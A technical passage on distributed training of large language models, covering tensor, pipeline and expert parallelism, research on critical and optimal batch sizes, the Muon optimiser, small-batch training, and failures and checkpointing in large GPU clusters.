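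Unlike sharding, tensor parallelism lets several GPUs work on the same sequence, so researchers can add chips without enlarging the batch. Shoeybi and colleagues trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs, with a batch of 512 sequences. They ran 64 copies of the model, each split across 8 GPUs. Each GPU ran at 76 percent of the speed that a single GPU reached on a smaller model.

### Pipeline parallelism

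In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage. It sends only its last layer's activations to the next chip, and receives the corresponding gradients in the backward pass. For the GPT-3 sequence above, each transfer is about 50 megabytes, so a pipeline can run across servers connected by slower links.

The difficulty is keeping all the stages busy. If the whole batch moved through the model at once, only one stage would be working at any time. *GPipe*, a 2018 paper from Google by Huang, Cheng and colleagues, divided the batch into micro-batches. When the first chip finishes a micro-batch, it passes the output to the second chip and starts on the next one. The chips add up the gradients from all the micro-batches and update the weights once, at the end, so the result is the same as without a pipeline.

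Some idle time remains at the beginning and end of every batch. Suppose there are p stages and m micro-batches, and each micro-batch takes one unit of time per stage. The last stage has to wait p − 1 units for its first micro-batch, so the batch takes m + p − 1 units, during which each stage works for m. The idle share is

(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

The backward pass has the same pattern and leaves the share unchanged. With 8 stages and 64 micro-batches, it is 7/71, or about 10 percent. With 8 micro-batches it is 47 percent, and with only one it is 87.5 percent. (Narayanan and colleagues compare idle time with working time instead, which gives 7/64, or 11 percent, for the first case.)

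Huang and colleagues found that a Transformer split into 8 stages trained nearly five times as fast with 32 micro-batches as with 1. They called the idle time almost negligible once there are at least four times as many micro-batches as stages. The formula still gives an idle time of 18 percent for 8 stages and 32 micro-batches, although they point out that chips can use part of the wait to recompute activations.

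Later schedules reduced memory use and idle time. GPipe runs all the forward passes before any backward pass, so each stage has to keep activations for all m micro-batches. Alternating forward and backward passes limits this to p micro-batches. Narayanan and colleagues also gave each GPU several short groups of layers from different parts of the model instead of one long group. With v groups per GPU, the pipeline fills v times as fast, which cuts idle time by a factor of v but increases traffic between stages by the same factor. Splitting the layers this way raised throughput by 10 percent or more. PipeDream avoids the wait by starting on new data before the weights are up to date, so its updates differ from those of ordinary synchronous training.

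### Why a pipeline needs a large batch

The micro-batches have to come from the current batch, because the next batch needs the updated weights. If the batch size is fixed, every additional copy of the pipeline leaves fewer micro-batches for the others. Suppose a batch has 2,048 sequences, each micro-batch is one sequence, and each copy of the model uses 8 pipeline stages of 8 tensor-parallel GPUs:

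| Copies of the model | GPUs | Micro-batches per copy | Idle share | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2,048 | 64 | 10% | 1 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 32 | 18% | 1.8 |
| 128 | 8,192 | 16 | 30% | 3.1 |
| 256 | 16,384 | 8 | 47% | 4.7 |

Using eight times as many GPUs in a pipeline makes training 4.7 times as fast, even if communication takes no time. Holding idle time to 10 percent would require a batch eight times as large, which helps only if the model still learns efficiently from it. So pipelines relieve the memory limit but face the same batch-size limit as data parallelism.

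For the same reason, Foreman warns against using up a large allocation of supercomputer time by adding copies of the model. Jobs on national machines may be expected to fill about 2,000 nodes, which already puts the batch past its critical size. Foreman recommends choosing the batch size first and using the remaining chips to divide the model.

### Expert parallelism

A mixture-of-experts model replaces one large block in a layer with many alternative blocks, called experts. A small component, the router, chooses a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, the router picks 8 of the 256 experts per layer, so each token uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. A training step takes about as much arithmetic as it would for an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters, but the chips have to store all 671 billion.

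Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips. *Mixture-of-Kittens*, a post by Sul, Brown and colleagues from the coding-tool company Cursor, gives the example of 256 experts on 64 GPUs, or 4 on each. At each layer that contains experts, every GPU sends its tokens' activations to the GPUs that hold their chosen experts, which then send back the results. The backward pass repeats both exchanges for the gradients. PyTorch's *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-training* explains that any GPU may have to send tokens to any other.

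These exchanges can take as long as the arithmetic. Sul and colleagues report that the expert layers can take more than half of training time. They wrote a single GPU program that combines the exchanges with the arithmetic, and it made Cursor's training 1.41 times as fast overall. Nebius, a cloud company, tested DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs with PyTorch's developers and measured a 32 percent gain just from faster communication between experts.

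Experts also increase the need for large batches. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of its 256 routed experts, so each expert processes only 1/32 of the tokens if the router spreads them evenly. An expert's weights take up as much memory and traffic as if it processed every token, but they are used on far fewer.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism are the only ways to divide training among chips. Chips can share a single matrix multiplication by splitting either the data (data parallelism) or the weight matrices (tensor parallelism). Otherwise, they must work on different multiplications, either in successive layers (pipeline parallelism) or in different experts of the same layer (expert parallelism). Training software often lists context parallelism, which divides a long text among chips, as a further method, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph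 treat it as data parallelism with extra communication in the attention layers.

### How developers combined the methods

The total number of GPUs is the product of the numbers of tensor-parallel GPUs, pipeline stages and model copies. Narayanan and colleagues recommend increasing tensor parallelism until it spans one server, then adding pipeline stages until the model fits in memory, and using the remaining GPUs for data parallelism. In their tests, a poor combination could halve the speed.

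A test with a trillion-parameter model used 3,072 GPUs, with 8-way tensor parallelism, 64 pipeline stages and 6 copies of the model. The GPUs ran at 52 percent of their peak speed, but this includes recomputing the forward pass to save memory. With that repeated work, the calculation uses 8 operations per parameter per token instead of the usual 6. Without it, utilisation was about 39 percent.

Developers used similar layouts for full training runs:

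| Model | GPUs | Tensor × pipeline × data | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM test, 1 trillion parameters (2021) | 3,072 A100 | 8 × 64 × 6 | 39% |
| Falcon-180B (2023) | 4,096 A100 | 8 × 8 × 64 | about 48% |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 16,384 H100 | 8 × 16 × 128 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800 | 1 × 16 × 128 | about 35% |

Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, shows why these methods are combined. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model takes up 2.9 terabytes. Dividing it among 8 × 8 GPUs would have put 45 gigabytes on each, but the GPUs had only 40. The institute therefore also used ZeRO to shard the optimiser state across the 64 copies of the model, which reduced the total to about 12 gigabytes per GPU and left room for activations. The utilisation in the table is an estimate based on the reported 7 million GPU-hours and 3.5 trillion training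 tokens.

Llama 3's training shows the batch limit in practice. Meta's technical report gives a utilisation of 43 percent on 8,192 GPUs with 64 copies of the model, and 41 percent on 16,384 GPUs with 128 copies. Meta kept the batch at 16 million tokens, so each copy's share fell from 32 sequences to 16, and Meta attributes the lower utilisation to this. The drop in utilisation is much smaller than the simple pipeline formula predicts because Meta gave each GPU several groups of layers. For texts of 131,000 tokens, Meta divided each text among 16 GPUs and reduced the number of copies to 8, and utilisation was 38 percent.

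DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism. Its H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, have slower links between them. DeepSeek used 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts of each layer over 64 GPUs. Its schedule, DualPipe, feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends and exchanges tokens for one micro-batch while doing the arithmetic for another. The company reported 2.66 million GPU-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at about 340 teraFLOP/s per GPU, or 35 percent of the chip's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, so utilisation measured against the 8-bit peak was about 17 percent.

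### Training software in 2026

By 2026, ready-made software offered all these methods together. *TorchTitan Update* (Simpson, 2026) lists recent open models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, that developers can train with five kinds of parallelism at once. NVIDIA reports that three widely used programs kept 97 to 98.5 percent of their speed per GPU when training DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 GPUs instead of 256. One of them, JAX, reached 1,025 teraFLOP/s per GPU, almost ten times its speed six months earlier. The gain came from software changes alone, and it was that large mainly because the earlier version used the new chips so poorly.

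Faster links have also changed which methods work best. In 2024 *TorchTitan* described full sharding as often sufficient up to about 512 GPUs, and pipelines as necessary beyond about 4,000. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) used no pipeline on 12,288 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs. These come in racks of 72, and the links inside a rack carry 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 100 between racks.

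Fan and colleagues treat tensor parallelism and full sharding as settings of a single method. Every matrix multiplication has two inputs, weights and activations, and the GPUs can divide either input and reassemble it just before use. Ignoring any overlap with arithmetic, communication takes least time when the number of tensor-parallel GPUs is

t = √(1.2 × (h′/s) × (speed of links in the tensor group / speed of links in the data group))

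where h′ is the width of the layer's middle part and s is the number of tokens per GPU. For a width of 32,768 and links that differ ninefold in speed, the best t is about 7 at 8,192 tokens per GPU and 13 at 2,048. When a fixed batch has to serve more GPUs, it therefore pays to divide the matrices further.

In a test on 256 GPUs with a shortened version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, their method was 26 percent faster than a tuned pipeline. The pipeline was held back mainly by its last stage, which had 20 percent more work than the average and kept the others waiting. The first stage spent 29 percent of each step on transfers and waiting, compared with 4.5 percent for a perfectly balanced pipeline. When Fan and colleagues enlarged the batch from about 1,000 sequences to 8,000, the pipeline had more micro-batches to work on, and their method's lead shrank to 16 percent. Their method also needed more memory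 in the comparisons at 256 to 1,024 GPUs.

Their largest test used a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters. On 12,288 GPUs it ran at 1,060 teraFLOP/s per GPU, 98 percent of the per-GPU speed on 4,096 GPUs. That result depended on increasing the batch along with the number of GPUs, from 34 million tokens to 101 million. With the batch fixed at 101 million tokens, doubling the number of GPUs from 6,144 to 12,288 made training 1.83 times as fast. These tests measured only speed, not whether a model learns efficiently from batches that large.

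## 2020 to 2026: measuring the useful batch size of language models

A batch of 100 million tokens can keep 12,000 GPUs busy, but it speeds up training only if the model learns enough from each step. McCandlish's team had tested their theory on only one language model, an LSTM. Since 2020, several groups have measured the critical batch size of Transformers. They agree that it grows during training, but disagree about what drives the growth and how far it continues.

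### A limit set by the loss

Kaplan and colleagues measured the critical batch size of two Transformers at each level of loss and fitted a simple formula:

critical batch size ≈ 200 million tokens / L^4.76

Here L is the loss per token, measured with natural logarithms. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 5 percent. The formula gives these batch sizes:

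| Loss | Critical batch size |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.27 million tokens |
| 3 | 1.1 million |
| 2.5 | 2.5 million |
| 2 | 7.4 million |

The critical batch size doubles each time the loss falls by about 13 percent. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, because both models had the same critical size at the same loss. A larger model can use larger batches only because it reaches a lower loss.

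The form of the equation is partly a guess. The noise scale should grow without limit as the loss approaches its lowest possible value. Kaplan and colleagues didn't know that value, so they chose a formula in which this happens as the loss approaches zero. Real text is never fully predictable, so the formula must fail at some loss above zero.

Their fits also implied that a thousand times the compute is best spent on a model about 155 times as large, trained with batches 5 times as large for only 1.2 times as many steps. Nearly all the extra compute could therefore go into more chips working in parallel, with hardly any increase in training time.

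This advice assumed that data should grow slowly. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers had been training their models on too little text, and that model size and data should grow about equally, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Training on more data takes more steps unless the batch size also grows.

### Batch sizes in published runs

OpenAI applied the theory to GPT-3, its 2020 language model. According to Merrill and colleagues, GPT-3's technical report explicitly mentions the noise scale. The batch size rose to 3.2 million tokens, which by Kaplan's formula is the critical size at a loss of about 2.4.

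Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, collected the batch sizes that developers have published. The table shows most of them, with DeepSeek-V3 added:

| Model | Developer | Year | Batch size in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | OpenAI | 2020 | 32,000, rising to 3.2 million |
| Gopher 280B | DeepMind | 2021 | 3 million, then 6 million |
| Chinchilla 70B | DeepMind | 2022 | 1.5 million, then 3 million |
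| PaLM 540B | Google | 2022 | 1 million, then 2 million, then 4 million |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | 2022 | 0.4 million, rising to 8.7 million |
| Llama 3 405B | Meta | 2024 | 4 million, then 8 million, then 16 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2024 | about 63 million |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 2025 | 67 million throughout |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 2026 | rising to 75.5 million |
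| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | rising to 94.4 million |

From GPT-3 to Kimi K2, the training data grew about 50-fold, from 300 billion to 15.5 trillion tokens. The batch size grew 21-fold, so the number of steps rose only about 2.5-fold, from 94,000 to 231,000. Llama 3 405B is an exception. Its batch size stayed at 8 million tokens until 2.87 trillion tokens into training, and Meta planned its learning rate schedule for 1.2 million steps.

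All the models with batches above 60 million tokens are mixtures of experts. In DeepSeek-V3, each expert processes only about 2 million tokens per step. Most measurements of the critical batch size come from models in which every parameter processes every token, so they may not apply to mixtures of experts.

### Data rather than model size

Larger models usually train on more data, so either model size or the amount of data could explain a larger critical batch size. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) varied the two separately in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* They trained Transformers with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text and tuned learning rate, momentum and other Adam settings for each batch size.

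For each model, Zhang and colleagues set a target loss equal to what a small-batch run reached after a given amount of data, then counted the steps that other batch sizes needed to reach it. Developers normally lower the learning rate on a schedule that fixes the length of the run in advance, so every possible length would have needed its own run. Zhang's team instead kept the learning rate constant and evaluated the model using a running average of its parameters. This worked about as well as the usual schedules and let them stop each run when it reached the target.

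When model and data grew together at about 20 tokens per parameter, the critical batch size grew as model size to the power 0.47, which meant a 2.7-fold increase from 151 million to 1.2 billion parameters. When only the model grew, with data fixed at 3.07 billion tokens, the exponent was 0.087, and the same increase in model size raised the critical batch size by only 20 percent. When only the data grew, for a model with 302 million parameters, the critical batch size rose about as much as when both grew. Zhang and colleagues also found that texts of 512 to 4,096 tokens gave similar results, and that it made no difference whether they enlarged a model by widening its layers or adding more.

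Two theoretical arguments support the result. As a network's layers get wider, its training approaches a limit where the loss at each step no longer depends on width, for any batch size. Past some width, then, widening the model further cannot raise the critical batch size on the same data. For linear regression, a much simpler problem, Zhang and colleagues proved that the critical batch size grows as a power of the amount of data. The exponent is between 0 and 0.5 if noise is the main source of error.

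The finding partly conflicts with Kaplan's formula, which implies that a larger model trained on the same data should have a clearly larger critical batch size because it reaches a lower loss. But both laws can hold if the ratio of data to parameters is fixed. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Power Lines* that loss is then a power law in the amount of data, so a critical batch size that follows a power law in loss also follows one in data. Kaplan's exponents even predict about the right growth, since their loss falls as D^−0.095 for D training tokens, which makes the critical batch size grow as D^0.45.

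### Two fits that differ by a factor of four

As a function of data alone, Zhang's fit is

critical batch size = 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens

Bergsma and colleagues trained about 400 models. For each model size and batch size, they trained on several amounts of data, such as 10, 20, 80 and 320 tokens per parameter, and fitted a curve of loss against data. From these curves they could read off how much data each batch size needs for any target loss, without a new run for each target. They obtained

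critical batch size = 0.0471 × D^0.462 sequences of 2,048 tokens

For 15 trillion training tokens, the first formula gives a batch size of 28 million tokens and the second gives 118 million. The second formula's output is in sequences, which are easy to mistake for tokens. That mistake would give a batch size of 58,000 tokens, less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek uses.

Zhang's fit is also quoted with a coefficient of 22.91. The two versions agree exactly if 22.91 applies to batches counted in sequences of 512 tokens and data counted in millions of tokens. In those units, the fit gives 998 sequences at 3.07 billion tokens, close to the 961 that Zhang's fixed-data fit gives for the 151-million-parameter model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) appears to use 22.91 for a batch in tokens, which would make every critical batch size 29 percent too large.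 If this is an error, it had little effect, because the paper then subtracts 20 percent and rounds down to a power of two.

Most of the gap between 28 million and 118 million comes from different definitions of the critical batch size. Zhang and colleagues allow 20 percent extra data, while Bergsma and colleagues use the original definition, which gives a value five times as large on the 2018 trade-off curve. Converted to Zhang's definition, 118 million becomes about 24 million, so Zhang's result is only 17 percent higher.

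This is good agreement for two teams with different data and methods, but 15 trillion tokens is far outside the range that Zhang's team tested. Their longest runs used about 25 billion tokens. Across that 600-fold gap, an error of 0.05 in the exponent would change the estimate by nearly 40 percent.

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, both trained on about 15 trillion tokens, used batches more than twice as large as Zhang's critical size and about half as large as Bergsma's. If Bergsma's fit holds at that scale, training with such a batch takes about 55 percent more data than training with a very small one to reach the same loss. DeepSeek and Moonshot may have accepted using more data to finish sooner, or their models may tolerate larger batches than the models in these studies.

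### Measuring from saved checkpoints

Zhang's and Bergsma's methods need many training runs from scratch. Merrill and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, wanted a cheaper measurement that did not rely on the noise scale. Their method, branched training, starts from a saved copy of a partly trained model:

1. Continue training from the copy several times, with the batch multiplied by a different factor k each time and the learning rate multiplied by √k.
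2. Train each branch on another 2 billion tokens.
3. Find the largest batch whose loss is no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch.

They applied it to OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, two language models whose training data is public. In both, the critical batch size began near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 texts of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens in total. The similar curves support Zhang's finding that model size has little effect on the critical batch size.

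The levelling-off is harder to reconcile with the other studies. If the critical size stops growing at 17 million tokens, its average over a run cannot exceed that figure, however long the run, whereas both formulas let the average grow without limit. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether their curves are compatible with growth in proportion to √D. Their method may have its own bias because a sudden change of batch size disturbs training for a while. If training needs more than 2 billion tokens to recover after a switch to a large batch, that batch would count as too large.

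The curves suggest starting with a small batch and enlarging it as the critical size grows. Merrill and colleagues tested this on OLMo 1B, with 608 billion tokens of ordinary training and 50 billion more while the learning rate fell to zero. One run began with 1,024 texts per batch, went to 2,048 after 168 billion tokens and to 4,096 after 503 billion. Two others kept the batch fixed:

| Batch size in texts | Steps saved | Loss before the final phase | Final loss |
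|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 0% | 2.606 | 2.549 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.589 | 2.543 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.596 | 2.551 |

The growing batch saved 43 percent of the steps and ended with the lowest loss. The case against the large fixed batch is much weaker than the paper suggests. The large batch saved 75 percent of the steps, and its final loss was only 0.002 above that of the small batch. All three final losses are within 0.01 of one another, a difference Merrill and colleagues treat as noise, and they ran each setup only once. The ranking changed on a set of standard question-answering tests, where the small batch did best, the growing batch second and the large batch last.

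### When the loss curves cross

Zhou and colleagues trained five models with 122 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 to 120 billion tokens of data, using batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. At first, models trained with small batches learned more from the same amount of data, as expected. Later the loss curves crossed, and models trained with larger batches reached low losses with less data, contrary to the 2018 trade-off formula.

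Zhou and colleagues replaced the critical batch size with a minimum batch size, below which a run never reaches a given loss, and an optimal batch size, which reaches that loss with the least data. Both rise as the target loss falls. The new curve they fit for data against steps has three pieces and ten parameters, subject to four conditions that make it smooth. Because the curve is so flexible, its good fit is weak evidence that its particular shape is right.

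The small batches probably hit a higher noise floor, because every run used the same learning rate. The largest batch was 117 times the size of the smallest, so by the square-root rule for Adam, the smallest batch should have had about one-eleventh the learning rate of the largest.

Zhou and colleagues chose a constant learning rate because many developers now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the rate stays constant for most of the run and falls only at the end. Their finding applies to the constant phase. The final decline removes much of the noise, so a small-batch run that looks worse before the decline may not produce a worse model.

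They also tried raising the batch size during the constant phase. Two models from the Qwen3 family trained with batches of 2, 4, 5 and 6 million tokens, moving to the next size every 125 billion tokens, while comparison runs stayed at 4 million. For the mixture-of-experts model, the growing batch gave a lower loss throughout. If all four stages were equally long, though, that run took about 12 percent more steps, so the lower loss came with some extra training time.

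### Two scaling laws from July 2026

Two papers from July 2026 put batch size directly into the formula for the loss. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposes a law with separate terms for the number of parameters N, the batch size M in tokens and the number of steps K:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

All the letters except N, M and K are constants fitted to training runs. When the amount of data, D, is fixed, so is M × K, and enlarging the batch therefore shrinks the third term and increases the last. Loss is lowest at the batch size where these two effects balance, which grows as D^(γ/(β + γ)) and does not depend on model size.

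The formula also explains why there can be a minimum batch size. If M is so small that the sum of E, A/N^α and B/M^β exceeds the target loss, no number of steps will reach that loss. The 2018 formula has a minimum number of steps but no minimum batch size. It implies that a batch of one example always uses data most efficiently, which, as Schaipp notes, conflicts with results for AdamW.

For 15 trillion tokens, the laws that Schaipp compares give very different optimal batch sizes:

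| Fit | Optimal batch size in tokens | At 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (2024) | 0.086 × D^0.688 | 100 million |
| Step-Law (2025) | 0.58 × D^0.571 | 19 million |
| Bergsma and colleagues (2025) | 62.7 × D^0.383 | 7 million |
| Schaipp (2026) | 0.667 × D^0.566 | 19 million |

Schaipp and Step-Law used the same training runs, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Those runs took nearly a million GPU-hours, and Schaipp's main practical result is that far fewer runs would be enough. With only two batch sizes for each combination of model and data, or 28 percent of the runs, the three-term law still gave an exponent of 0.555, while fitting the best batch sizes directly gave 0.21. However, the fitted value of E was about zero, which would mean that a large enough model could predict text perfectly. Schaipp takes this as a sign that the law does not capture the effect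 of model size properly.

Schaipp's law assumes that the batch size stays the same throughout a run. Li and colleagues worked out how it should change. In their formula for the final loss, the gradient noise at step t adds an amount proportional to

η_t² / (B_t × R_t)

where η_t is the learning rate at that step, B_t is the batch size and R_t is the sum of the learning rates of all later steps. Noise does more harm late in a run, when fewer steps remain to correct it. For a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of data, the total noise is lowest when moving a few examples from one step to another no longer changes it. This happens when B_t is proportional to η_t/√R_t.

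The best batch schedule therefore follows from the learning-rate schedule:

| Learning rate | Best batch size | Perplexity reduction, 1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Starts at half the average and rises ever faster | 14.6% |
| Constant, then falling to zero | Rises from 0.53 to 2.3 times the average, then stays there (if the fall takes the last tenth of the steps) | 2.5% |
| Cosine curve falling to zero | Near the average for most of the run, then falls towards zero | 0.8% |
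| Straight line falling to zero | Constant | None predicted |

The new batch-size schedule brings large gains only when the learning rate stays high to the end of training. In tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters, it saved about 15 percent of the compute for Llama-type models and 6 percent for mixtures of experts. The static batches used for comparison were small, about 260,000 tokens for the Llama-type models. According to the formula, the advantage shrinks as the average batch grows, but it was still noticeable when Li and colleagues made the batch eight times as large. The advantage disappeared when they trained entirely with 16-bit numbers.

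McCandlish and colleagues argued in 2018 that the batch should grow because the noise scale grows. Li and colleagues instead treat the noise scale as constant and enlarge the batch because there is less and less time left to correct errors.

The two July papers mostly answer different questions, since Schaipp's law gives the best average batch and Li's gives the best way to distribute it over the run. But they disagree about small batches. For a learning rate that falls in a straight line and has the best possible starting value, Li's formula makes the excess loss proportional to

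√((X + G² × B) / D)

where X is the variance of the gradient across examples and G² is the squared size of the average gradient. For a fixed D, the smallest batch always gives the lowest loss, as in the 2018 theory. In Schaipp's law, very small batches are worse.

Li and colleagues also tested a common belief that lowering the learning rate and enlarging the batch are interchangeable because only their ratio matters. They compared nine pairs of runs with the same ratio at every step and the same amount of data. Lowering the learning rate gave a lower loss in all nine pairs, by 0.017 to 0.743. The largest gaps occurred where the runs with growing batches had a very low learning rate from the start. At the highest learning rates the gap was at most about 0.03, so enlarging the batch sometimes works nearly as well.

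### Muon

Changing the optimiser can also change how large a batch is useful. Adam treats every parameter separately. Muon, which Moonshot used in a modified form for Kimi K2, treats each weight matrix as a whole. An update works as follows:

1. Keep a running average of the matrix's gradients, as in SGD with momentum.
2. Scale it so that its overall size is 1.
3. Make its strength about equal in all directions.
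4. Multiply the result by the learning rate and subtract it from the weights.

In the third step, "strength" means the matrix's singular values, which are the amounts by which it stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. In an ordinary gradient, a few singular values are much larger than the rest. Muon brings all the singular values close to 1 without changing the directions, so a weak but consistent part of the gradient has as much effect as a strong one.

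Computing singular values exactly would be slow, so Muon repeats a short calculation that uses only matrix multiplications, for which GPUs are built. *Muon* (2025), a paper comparing the optimiser with AdamW, uses five rounds of this Newton–Schulz iteration. Each round changes every singular value s to

3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵

A value of 0.01 becomes 0.03, then 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and finally 0.70. Starting values of 0.1 and 1 end at 0.71 and 0.70. Directions that differed in strength by a factor of 100 therefore end up almost equal. The paper then multiplies the update by a constant so that its typical size matches AdamW's, so the two optimisers can share a learning rate.

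In that paper, Muon reached any given loss with 48 to 52 percent of the compute that AdamW needed. This saves time at any batch size, because training on about half the data with the same batch size takes about half as many steps.

*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) tests whether Muon also allows larger batches than AdamW. It divides the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss by the number Muon needs. If this ratio stays constant as the batch grows, both optimisers lose efficiency at the same rate and have the same critical batch size. If it rises, Muon loses efficiency more slowly and has a larger critical batch size. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the ratio generally rose with batch size at high target losses and did not fall at low ones. *Muon* also reports a rising ratio.

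*Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) reported a less favourable result on a Llama model with 320 million parameters, where Muon needed less data than AdamW at small and moderate batch sizes but the gap narrowed at the largest ones. The critical batch size also fell as momentum averaged gradients over more steps.

There is therefore good evidence that Muon needs less data than AdamW, but not yet that it has a larger critical batch size. At the low losses that matter most for a finished model, the first study shows only that Muon keeps its data advantage as batches grow. Even so, a developer who switches from AdamW to Muon can increase the batch size, giving up some of the data saving, and still use no more data than before.

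### The case for small batches

Many practitioners believe very small batches make language models train badly. A developer with one or two GPUs may therefore use gradient accumulation, in which a chip processes several small batches in turn and adds up their gradients before updating the model. This imitates a large batch, but it takes as long as running the small batches separately and produces one update instead of several.

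Marek and colleagues (2025) argue in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* that this is usually wasteful. They trained language models with batches as small as a single sequence and found that training was stable, less sensitive to the choice of settings and at least as good as with large batches for the same compute. Even plain SGD without momentum worked, although researchers generally consider it unsuitable for language models. It saves a lot of memory because it stores no running averages.

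Marek and colleagues' explanation is that earlier comparisons adjusted the learning rate but not the decay rate of Adam's running average of squared gradients. If 95 percent of the old average carries over at each step, the weight of past gradients halves about every 13.5 steps. This half-life covers about 6,900 sequences with batches of 512, but only 13 or 14 with a batch of one, far too few for a reliable average. Marek and colleagues keep the half-life constant in tokens instead of steps, so when the batch shrinks from 512 to one, the share that carries over rises from 95 percent to 0.95^(1/512), or about 99.99 percent.

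This result supports the 2018 theory, in which small batches make the best use of data, and casts doubt on the fits that show an optimal batch size of many millions of tokens. The only tuning Schaipp describes for the runs behind his law is a search over learning rates at each batch size, and Zhou's team did not adjust even the learning rate. Part of the apparent harm from small batches may therefore come from using settings that suit large ones. The size of this effect is unclear because nobody has repeated the trillion-token runs with the half-life corrected.

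Small batches would in any case take too long for the largest models. Training on 15 trillion tokens with a batch of one 4,096-token sequence would require 3.7 billion steps, or almost 12 years at ten steps a second.

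## 2024 to 2026: synchronous training on 100,000 chips and across sites

In short speed tests, synchronous training now scales well to about a thousand chips. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's newest system trained DeepSeek-V3 to the MLPerf target in 16 minutes on 256 GPUs and in about four minutes on 1,024. NVIDIA (2026) gives the 1,024-GPU time as 4.14 minutes, so the larger run used only about 3 percent more total GPU time.

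Larger clusters lose more efficiency. In the same November round, NVIDIA's previous system, the GB300, took 8.03 minutes on 1,024 GPUs. In June, CoreWeave had taken 2.02 minutes on 8,192 of the same GPUs. With eight times as many GPUs, training was therefore only four times as fast and used twice the GPU time. The comparison is rough because the two rounds used different software, and the times don't show whether the steps became slower or the larger batch needed more data. The largest November runs, by NVIDIA and Microsoft, used 10,240 GPUs each.

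These tests are too short to show what goes wrong in a real training run. The two-minute run on 8,192 GPUs used about 0.03 years of GPU time. Even if each GPU failed once a year on average, about 97% of such runs would finish without a failure. A full run lasts months, so some chips are certain to fail.

### Why one failed chip stops the rest

The all-reduce needs every chip's gradient, so if one chip stops, all the others wait for it. A chip running at 90 percent of normal speed can slow the whole cluster to about that speed.

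A GPU failure is more disruptive when the model is split across many GPUs. In Llama 3 405B's main layout, each copy of the model took up 128 GPUs, so one failed GPU leaves a copy without some of its weights and the other 127 GPUs unable to do useful work. Google's 2016 remedy of discarding the last few gradients to arrive in each step wastes a lot of computation here, because 128 GPUs produce each gradient.

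The chance of a failure grows with the number of chips. Suppose each chip suffers one interruption a year on average. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so the time between interruptions on 150,000 chips is

526,000 minutes / 150,000 = 3.5 minutes

Meta published an unusually detailed record of such failures in its technical report on Llama 3. Over 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, the run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, for example to update software. The other 419 were unexpected:

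| Cause | Unexpected interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| GPU memory | 72 |
| Software bug | 54 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 |
| Everything else | 78 |

The run still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and engineers had to make major interventions only three times.

Unexpected interruptions came every 3.1 hours on average, or once for every 5.8 years of GPU time. At that rate, 150,000 GPUs would have one about every 20 minutes. The assumed rate of one interruption per chip per year is therefore about six times what Meta experienced, though other chips and newer, denser systems may fail more or less often.

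### Checkpoints, spare machines and smaller clusters

The standard protection is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and the optimiser's running averages. After a failure, the software replaces the broken machine with a spare, loads the last checkpoint on all the chips and repeats the steps since then. Saving more often means less work to repeat but more time spent saving. If each save holds up training for a time s, the saves are T apart, a restart takes r and interruptions come every M on average, then

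share of time lost ≈ s/T + (T/2 + r)/M

The T/2 is there because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The loss is lowest when T = √(2 × s × M). The table assumes that each save costs 10 seconds and compares two restart times:

| Time between interruptions | Best time between saves | Lost with 10-minute restarts | Lost with 30-second restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 186 minutes (Llama 3) | 7.9 minutes | 10% | 4.5% |
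| 20 minutes (150,000 chips at Llama 3's rate) | 2.6 minutes | 62% | 15% |
| 3.5 minutes (150,000 chips, one interruption a year each) | 1.1 minutes | no progress | 45% |

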